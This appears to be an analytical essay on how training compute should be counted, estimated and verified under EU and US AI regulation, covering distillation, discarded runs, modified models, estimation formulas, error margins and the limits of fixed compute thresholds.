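The case for leaving out a teacher model's compute is mainly practical. A start-up that trains on answers bought from another company's model usually can't find out how much compute went into that model. Even if it could, the teacher might have had its own teacher, and it's unclear how far back the count should go.

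Counting the teacher's compute in full towards every student can also be disproportionate. Suppose the company in the example uses its teacher to produce ten small chatbots for phones, each trained with only 10^22 FLOP. With the teacher included, all ten would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The developer could still try to persuade the Commission that the chatbots lack the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it would bear the burden of proof for each one. The same 2×10^25 operations would also appear in ten different reports.

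Casper and colleagues partly address the problem of missing information. They would accept reasonable estimates and set a separate threshold for cost, since a company that buys another model's answers has invoices for them even if it doesn't know the compute. But their rule covers what a developer itself spends, including on purchases. A company that buys answers would therefore seem to count only the compute used to generate them, not the seller's training run. If so, the rule closes the loophole only for companies that train their own teacher models.

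Pistillo and Villalobos suggest instead adjusting the student's figure to allow for a saving of up to about ten times. For the European total in the example, a tenfold adjustment gives 9.5×10^25, while assuming a saving of 60% gives about 2.4×10^25. Both are above the threshold, but the first is about four times the second, so the result depends heavily on the chosen factor, and a developer and a regulator could argue about that factor for every model. The adjusted figure would also no longer be a count of operations anyone performed.

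The loophole argument is strongest where a company trains a powerful teacher, keeps it off the market and sells only the student. European law may already cover some of these teachers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, just using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product can count as placing it on the market. An official could argue that generating the training data for a commercial model is such a process. The systemic-risk duties would then apply to the teacher in the example itself, because its 2×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this argument.

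An easier solution for reporting is to give the teacher its own line. The developer would name the teacher and its owner and state its training compute if known, without adding it to the student's total. The reports for ten phone chatbots trained with the same teacher would all name it, so a reader could see both the dependence and the double counting. Casper and colleagues propose a similar itemised account, in which the developer describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies any exemption. Officials could leave the threshold unchanged while they learned how common it was to use a teacher.

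### Discarded runs

The Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. The Commission similarly excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learnt from it, such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. This is sensible for basic research, because an experiment may inform five later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are inevitable but argue that a blanket exclusion would let developers hide a substantial part of the work.

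The disagreement is partly about the word "discarded", which covers different kinds of events. If a hardware fault destroys a week of training and the company restarts from a saved copy, the lost work contributes nothing to the model. But if the company trains five versions side by side and releases the best, the other four do contribute, because the company chose the released version by comparing it with them.

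The Commission already accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to obtain the 10. The same logic applies when a developer trains five versions of a model and keeps the best, but the guidelines would probably exclude the other four because they only showed staff which version was better. If the hypothetical model's discarded branches were rival versions like these, counting them too, for consistency, would raise the European total to 1.45×10^25.

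A developer that discards 90% of a batch of synthetic data counts the compute used to generate the whole batch, while one that discards the entire batch after a failed experiment counts none of it. This is defensible because the failed batch was never used to train the model, but it gives a company near the threshold a reason to describe a poor batch as a failed experiment.

A better rule would count every version trained as a candidate for release and exclude research and accidents. Companies would still have some discretion over how to label each run, so they would need to list the excluded runs with a short reason for each.

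### Public synthetic data and safety work

The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. Text collected from the web now includes some written by models, and nobody can trace the compute behind every page. Casper and colleagues agree with the exclusion, partly because records of where open data and models came from are often inconsistent. They also argue that freely available resources set a minimum level of capability that everybody can reach without effort.

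A company can lower its reported total by publishing its own synthetic data. If the company in the example did so, its European total would fall from 9.5×10^24 to 8×10^24 without any change to the model. Casper and colleagues would let regulators count anything that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The European annex has no such rule. Publishing the data benefits outside researchers, but it also helps rivals, so a company would be most likely to do it when its total is near the threshold.

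If every operation counts toward a threshold, a company just below it might skip some safety training to stay under it. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. The Commission exempts the tests but not the refusal training, because that training updates the model's weights.

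Training that is only for safety is hard to identify. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to cause accidents and also more useful to customers. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and would ask developers for a justification that an auditor can check.

The exemption for testing is worth having because counting test compute could give developers a reason to test less. Exempting safety training is probably not worth arguing over. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so counting it would rarely change whether a model passed a threshold. However, that estimate is based on work from 2023 and is weak evidence about models that go through long reinforcement learning. In the hypothetical model, reinforcement learning uses a third as much compute as pre-training,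 and a developer that claimed half of it was for safety would subtract 10^24 FLOP from the total.

### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. No regulator could supervise everyone who made them, so the rules need to specify how large a modification must be before they apply.

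Pistillo and Villalobos derive a cutoff for counting fine-tuning compute from *Chinchilla*, a study of how models improve with scale. In their calculation, a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Because errors vary by about 1% between comparable runs, Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement before concluding that extra training made a difference. Reducing the error to 98% of its former value takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15%. Fine-tuning would count towards the American threshold of 10^26 operations only if it used more than 15% of the original compute, in which case all of it would count.

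This would spare small companies, but fine-tuning below the cutoff would not count at all. A model with 9×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another 14% of fine-tuning used 1.026×10^26 operations in total, yet it would stay below the reporting threshold because only the pre-training would count. The method also measures average prediction error, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve one narrow skill without changing that average much.

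The European Commission also uses a share of compute, but to decide who is responsible for a modified model. If the original developer keeps training its model, before or after release, the additional training counts as part of the same model and toward the same compute total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For most models, the company then needs to document only the modification. If the original already counted as a model with systemic risk, the modified one does as well, and the company has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification, and the Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor.

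Suppose another company takes the hypothetical model, trained with 9.5×10^24 FLOP, and trains it with a further 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.05×10^25. Neither company has to notify the Commission, because the original developer's model is still below the 10^25 threshold and the second company's addition is far below a third of the original compute. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, it would have crossed the threshold and had to notify.

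The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) contained a rule for this case. A company that knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the compute used for the original model would have added its own compute and compared the total with 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines dropped this test for companies that modify models. This leaves a gap for original models trained with between roughly 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since a smaller model can't reach the threshold with an addition of less than a third of its original compute. The Commission could still hold the second company responsible, because the one-third mark is only an indication and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a clear rule like the one in the consultation would be better than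 relying on that.

The final text also made the test depend on what the modifier knows. In the draft, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk was a third of the legal threshold, or about 3×10^24 FLOP, however much compute the original model had used. The final text sets it at a third of the original model's actual compute, so someone modifying a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP before becoming responsible. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is about 30 times lower. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret may therefore leave customers who modify its model with duties they would otherwise have avoided.

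SB 53 is less clear about modified models. Its definition of a frontier model includes the compute of the original run, so a start-up that spends 10^23 operations fine-tuning an open model trained with 2×10^26 appears to have produced a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the start-up itself has used far less than that. On the more natural reading, the act doesn't cover the start-up, though a stricter official could argue that the original run counts by definition, whoever carried it out.

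SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule for fine-tuning. It would have covered a model fine-tuned from one already trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up could have checked the fine-tuning compute and cost against its own records.

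## How training compute is calculated and how exact the figure is

Once a developer knows which stages of training to count, it has to estimate the compute used in each. It can work from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to distinguish a small model from a frontier model, but not to determine whether a model with an estimate near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP exceeds it.

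### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips reach on average.

The European Commission works through an example in the annex to its guidelines. A developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. This figure already combines N and L, because 200 chips running for 1,000 hours do the same amount of work as 1,000 chips running for 200 hours. It equals 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3×10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

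7.2×10^8 × 3×10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08×10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the developer uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate, because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives from memory or another calculation finishes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. If that range also applied to the image generator, its total could be between 4.3×10^22 and 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model of this kind as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, so the generator's classification depends on the assumed utilisation of 50%.

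Developers can measure their own utilisation, which in this calculation means the operations a chip completed as a share of the most it could have completed. A monitoring tool may instead show the share of time the chip was busy. A chip that was busy 95% of the time may have completed only 40% of the operations it could have, and putting 95% into the formula would more than double the calculated training compute.

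### Counting from the model

For a standard language model, a developer can also use this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 is the number of operations that each parameter needs for each token:

- **Prediction (2 operations).** The chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total.
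- **Finding the parameter's share of the error (2 operations).** This takes another multiplication and addition, and shows which way to adjust the parameter.
- **Passing the error back (2 operations).** The chip sends the error to the previous layer of the model, so that it can adjust the parameters there too.

Prediction is called the forward pass, and the other two steps make up the backward pass. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. Frozen parameters don't need their share of the error, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for each one instead of six.

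One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 = 7.5×10^22 FLOP

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. Another model in the annex trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of the dataset instead would report less than 1% of the real figure.

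### Where the shortcut fails

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3.6×10^24, well below it. The second figure is correct, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but limits the formula to dense models, which use all of them for every token.

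Long texts cause a smaller error. A language model compares each token with the ones before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. The formula 6·P·D leaves this growth out. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They advise using the detailed calculation if developers start training mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

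The Commission's test for when this error is negligible appears to contain a mistake. A footnote in the annex compares the number of parameters with one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would pass until its input approached 12 billion tokens, so the test excludes practically nothing. The cited paper, by Kaplan and colleagues, compares the input length with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. Widths are usually in the thousands, so a model with a long input can fail that test.

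Reinforcement learning is the most serious problem because it isn't clear what D should be. Take the hypothetical model from the previous section, and suppose it is dense and has 100 billion parameters. It writes 7 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks, and the company trains it on the most useful 1 trillion. Writing needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token:

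- writing the attempts: 2 × 10^11 × 7×10^12 = 1.4×10^24 FLOP
- training on the selected ones: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6×10^23 FLOP

The total is 2×10^24 FLOP. The shortcut gives 6×10^23, or 30% of the total, if D is the 1 trillion tokens used for training, and 4.2×10^24, or about twice the total, if D is all 7 trillion.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP searching for each move and about 10^11 FLOP training on that move. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of this compute.

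### Choosing between the methods

The hardware method works in all of these cases because it covers all the computation the chips did. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation for that reason and because it reveals less about a model's design. The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but considers the architecture formula more precise and often preferable.

The EU's counting rules favour the formula more than Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may leave out evaluations and the training of reward models, but the compute used for these can't be separated from a total for the whole cluster. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend against excluding particular techniques. Since the Commission has excluded several, it makes sense to calculate the compute for each stage from the model and use the hardware total as a check.

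Comparing the hardware estimate with the 6·P·D estimate is a weak check if the developer measures utilisation in the usual way. Engineers usually count the tokens the cluster processes per second, multiply by the operations each token needs, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. For a dense model with P parameters, trained on N chips that each have peak speed H, utilisation U is therefore 6·P × (tokens per second) ÷ (N·H). Putting this into the hardware formula cancels N and H and leaves 6·P·D, where D is the number of training tokens, so the two methods agree because they are the same calculation. An independent check needs a separate measurement, such as the chips' own operation counters or their electricity use.

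### Precision, repeated work and forecasts

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length typically doubles a chip's speed. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations.

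Precision still matters in the hardware formula because H has to be the chip's speed in the number format used for training. A developer that trained in 8 bits but entered the chip's 16-bit speed would report about half the true total. When a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using its speed for the shortest one, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

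The paper does not count all operations equally for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. It suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, which it gets by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy. This is a mistake if all operations count equally, since an addition is one operation however little electricity it uses.

A hardware estimate can also be too high if it includes calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, which neither the EU nor the Forum counts. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, so a figure read directly from the chips would be a third too high.

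The largest errors may come from forecasting. A developer has to make its first estimate before pre-training starts, when the later stages are only planned. According to Erben and colleagues, developers have only a rough idea of the total when they plan their infrastructure, 3 to 12 months ahead. By the last two weeks before training, they have fixed the configuration and committed the chips, so they can estimate with high confidence. Chip failures have a fairly small effect. During Meta's training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict, since a developer may continue it for as long as the model improves.

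### Thirty per cent and five per cent

The European Commission accepts any method as long as the developer's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the Forum's applies only to small calculations that a developer may leave out of the formula, such as the step that chooses which experts receive a token. It does not cover uncertainty about utilisation or errors in forecasts.

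An estimate can still meet one limit and fail the other. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula leaves out about 6% of the compute, which is more than the Forum allows but well within the Commission's margin.

The hypothetical company's estimate was 9.5×10^24 FLOP. A margin of 30% gives a range from 6.65×10^24 to 1.235×10^25, which includes the threshold of 10^25. With the same margin, the range around any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 also includes the threshold. Under the guidelines, whether a company has to notify depends on the estimate itself. The hypothetical company doesn't have to, but a company with an estimate of 1.1×10^25 does, even though its true figure might be lower than the first company's.

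This gives a company near the threshold a reason to choose whichever method produces the smaller number. Erben and colleagues present a comparison of 23 models in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, and they cite a maximum of about two. If one estimate is more than 1.86 times the other (1.3 ÷ 0.7), the two estimates can't both be accurate to within 30%, so at a factor of two at least one must break the Commission's rule.

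Erben and colleagues would combine the two estimates using the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. Suppose the formula gives 8×10^24 and the hardware gives 1.2×10^25. Their ordinary average is exactly 10^25, but their harmonic mean is 9.6×10^24, just under the threshold. It would be better for the company to report both figures and explain the gap, because averaging hides its cause. Engineers can usually find the cause of a gap this size, such as repeated work or the wrong peak speed.

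### What a compute report should contain

A useful report gives the total, the method, the assumptions, the uncertainty and a separate line for each stage. The hypothetical company could report its 9.5×10^24 FLOP as follows. The teacher model that generated the company's synthetic data has 250 billion parameters, and the error margins in this example are invented.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Error | Range |
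|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens | 6×10^24 | 5%; tokens logged | 5.7–6.3×10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 250 billion parameters × 3 trillion tokens written | 1.5×10^24 | 20%; discarded samples estimated | 1.2–1.8×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4×10^24 for attempts + 6×10^23 for training | 2×10^24 | 30%; forecast | 1.4–2.6×10^24 |
| **Total** | | **9.5×10^24** | | **8.3×10^24–1.07×10^25** |

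The total range is less than half as wide as the one from a flat 30% margin, even though it assumes that all three errors are in the same direction. It still includes the threshold, but an official can now see that reinforcement learning accounts for half of the uncertainty and can ask for a new figure when that stage ends.

The company should also check the figure against its hardware records. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would need about 43 days for pre-training. If the records show 90 days, either utilisation was much lower or the report leaves out some of the compute.

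The itemised account that Casper and colleagues propose goes further by including the cost of each activity as well as the compute, and an explanation of every estimate. They acknowledge that such reports create work for companies and could expose sensitive information.

Under European law, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines say the notification should state the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and describe the method, including any approximations. With a 30% margin of error, the true figure in that example could be anywhere from 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25, so the second digit suggests more precision than the estimate has. The guidelines expect developers to document their uncertainties, but don't list these or a breakdown of compute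 by stage among the contents of the notification.

The other document is the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Annex XI of the AI Act requires it to cover the computational resources used, the training time, "other relevant details" of the training, and energy consumption. Those "relevant details" could include an error range and a list of stages, but the annex doesn't list either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* for compiling this information. If the AI Office requests items from the form, it has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request.

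The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had signatories fill in the compute and energy sections according to any measurement rules the Commission adopts under Article 53(5) of the Act. Binding rules of that kind could settle the method, which the guidelines leave to each developer.

The notification may contain only a forecast of training compute, and the guidelines' instructions for it don't call for a corrected figure when training ends. The developer has to keep its technical documentation up to date, but the AI Office sees it only on request. The office should therefore request the compute section of that documentation for every notified model after training. Comparing the final figures with the forecasts would also show whether the 30% margin is realistic, which nobody outside the companies can currently judge.

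### Checking a figure from outside

How well an outsider can estimate a model's training compute depends on what the developer has published. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta disclosed enough to calculate the figure of about 4×10^25 FLOP given above. Suppose Meta had disclosed only that it used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. According to Erben and colleagues, large training runs usually last two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation. Those figures give a range of 1.7×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, all of which is above the EU's threshold.

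The same calculation is less conclusive for GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. With the Commission's peak speed for that chip, the range is 7.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold. An outsider would need the length of the run or the utilisation to narrow the range.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates training compute for hundreds of them. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, and another 126 that might be above it. The public evidence was therefore inconclusive for nearly two in five of these models.

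A regulator can request more information. The simplest check that Erben and colleagues describe is to compare a company's hardware estimate with its architecture estimate, and perhaps with a third based on electricity use. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a violation. That tolerance is far too generous for methods that normally agree to within a factor of two. A company could report 9×10^24 FLOP by one method and 8×10^25 by the other and still pass. Companies should at least have to explain any difference greater than a factor of two. Even then, a company that falsified its numbers consistently would pass, because the regulator has no figures from any other source.

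Cloud providers have independent evidence of training compute because they bill customers for chip time. Their records generally give an upper limit on the size of a training run, since customers also use the chips for other work. A developer can get around this check by splitting a run between providers, and the records aren't independent if the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as its cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need another government's help to compel disclosure. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to support their own figures. An honest company near the threshold would have good reason to do so.

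Chip counts are more useful for finding companies that have reported nothing. President Biden's order, since revoked, required companies to disclose clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in 29. Officials could compare a register of such clusters with the notifications they had received to see which companies were able to train a frontier model but had reported nothing. The register would not show whether those companies had trained one. Erben and colleagues also discuss inferring compute from a model's test scores, but this can provide only a rough warning because better training methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute.

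Public disclosure was already rare when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025. Among the companies releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods and compute use. None of the American or European laws described here requires a developer to publish the training-compute figure for a model released in 2026. If the developer also withholds the parameter and token counts, outsiders can't use the architecture formula and have to estimate compute from reported chip numbers and typical running times. Such estimates are uncertain by a factor of about six, as for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning may increase the uncertainty, because outsiders often don't know how long that stage lasted or how many chips it used.

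## What a training-compute figure tells as methods change

Even an exact training-compute figure can be a poor guide to what a model can do, because better methods get more capability out of the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many tasks, including coding and search.

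How much changes in training methods matter depends on what the compute figure is for. It shows roughly how much hardware and money a company put into training a model. It also helps officials guess how capable the model is, and therefore how dangerous it might be, and it determines which companies have legal duties. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic in 2026 as it was in 2023, so the figure still works as a record of resources, but the resulting model is probably much more capable.

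### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that three correlations link training compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures have greater consequences.

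Each link in the chain from training compute to risk is only a loose correlation. Some abilities get worse as models grow, at least temporarily, and the harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that compute affected risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be about 0.5. This example shows why Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

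They still prefer training compute as a measure, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it easily before the model exists, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. It is also fairly hard to manipulate, since a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks a contaminant's concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

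Hooker, the best-known critic of fixed thresholds, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that her critique lacks nuance about the role thresholds can and should play. Their reply is good but incomplete. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer mainly faces extra paperwork, and in the EU can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. But if the threshold misses a dangerous model, officials may never examine it, and most of the changes in AI since 2024 have made misses more likely.

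### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. According to Epoch AI, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training (everything after it) until around September 2024. New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, while tripling pre-training raises it to 301.

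Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can spend $20 million and $2 million instead, which cuts the total by a factor of about nine. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

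OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't because experiments on larger models take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and rivals were ahead in coding.

Compute still predicts capability fairly well among models trained in the same way. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other and probably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed at least as well as that trend predicts. But a legal threshold has to compare models from every developer and every year, and their training methods differ.

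The size of the change is consistent with estimates cited by Heim and Koessler that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, and in this case a newer model overtook one trained with more compute in about a year.

The effect may not last. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further growth at that rate would substantially raise the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no law requires it to publish the compute figure needed to check that prediction.

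If Epoch is right, total training compute will again become a better guide to capability, provided that the count includes reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, in which developers keep reusing old base models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute. Compute thresholds would then stop working altogether, because capability could rise a long way while the total barely moved. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in early 2025. GPT-5 is a partial example, but one large reduction in training compute does not establish a continuing trend.

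### Capability that the training figure misses

Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability, because it can transfer much of what a large model learned to a small one. The small model's own training-compute figure may be far below any threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer.

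Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute each time it runs, called inference compute. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. The hypothetical model from the previous sections has 100 billion parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes 10^16 FLOP, and if it makes 100 attempts of that length, 10^18. The compute per question has then risen 10,000-fold, while the training figure is still 9.5×10^24 FLOP.

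Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with inference compute. These figures are illustrative. Ansari also compares the main threshold schemes and finds that none attaches any duty to inference compute.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference compute, since developers can substitute training and inference compute for each other. A model's total inference compute mostly reflects how popular it is. At 10^16 FLOP each, about 950 million answers would use as much compute as the hypothetical model's entire training. Compute per task is a better indicator of capability, so a developer that reports a test result should also report how much compute the model could use on each question.

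### Two opposite drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability developers get from a given amount of compute. As it improves, reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute. Nobody knows with any confidence how fast it is improving at the frontier. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring it there would require prohibitively expensive experiments, and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. The table therefore uses two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold improvement each year. The last column shows the compute used in the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, the long-run trend that Heim and Koessler report. All projections start at 10^25 FLOP.

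| Years later | Same capability, efficiency ×3 a year | Same capability, efficiency ×6 a year | Largest runs, ×4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | 4×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 | 1.6×10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 | 6.4×10^26 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the compute at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster one. After three years at the faster rate, matching it would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

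The price of compute also falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, assuming each H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. This seems optimistic, because at a more typical utilisation of 40% the same rent gives about $12.5 million. They cite a finding that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of the original capability from $12.5 million to about $700,000 after two years.

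Growing budgets push more models over a fixed threshold. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially been reported above 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates added a few more. Erben and colleagues later forecast the cumulative number for three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges across those dates ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

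A fixed compute threshold can therefore catch a growing number of models well behind the frontier while missing efficient models that match the ones it was designed to catch.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models it wants to monitor. If it wants to keep monitoring every model as capable as the original one, the threshold in the table should fall to 1.1×10^24 after two years. If it wants to monitor only the largest new models, the threshold should rise to 1.6×10^26. The higher threshold is about 144 times the lower one, even at the slower rate of efficiency improvement.

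Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They want officials to spend limited staff time on the models about which least is known. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models.

Epoch AI's figures cast doubt on the plan for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. As of September 2025, most of the best models since GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Public evidence puts GPT-4's compute between 7.8×10^24 and 4.7×10^25 FLOP, so three times that is between 2.3×10^25 and 1.4×10^26. A 10^26 threshold could easily have missed most of the leading models of the time. American legislators have already chosen that number, so the same doubt applies to their laws. Newer models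 may well have used more compute, but it is hard to tell without reported figures.

Another option is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. Officials wouldn't have to keep updating it, but it would follow the biggest models, which aren't always the best. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute after two and a half years, and the threshold would have been 5.6 times. Most of the best models would have been below it. Erben and colleagues add that companies could influence the threshold by timing or exaggerating their announcements.

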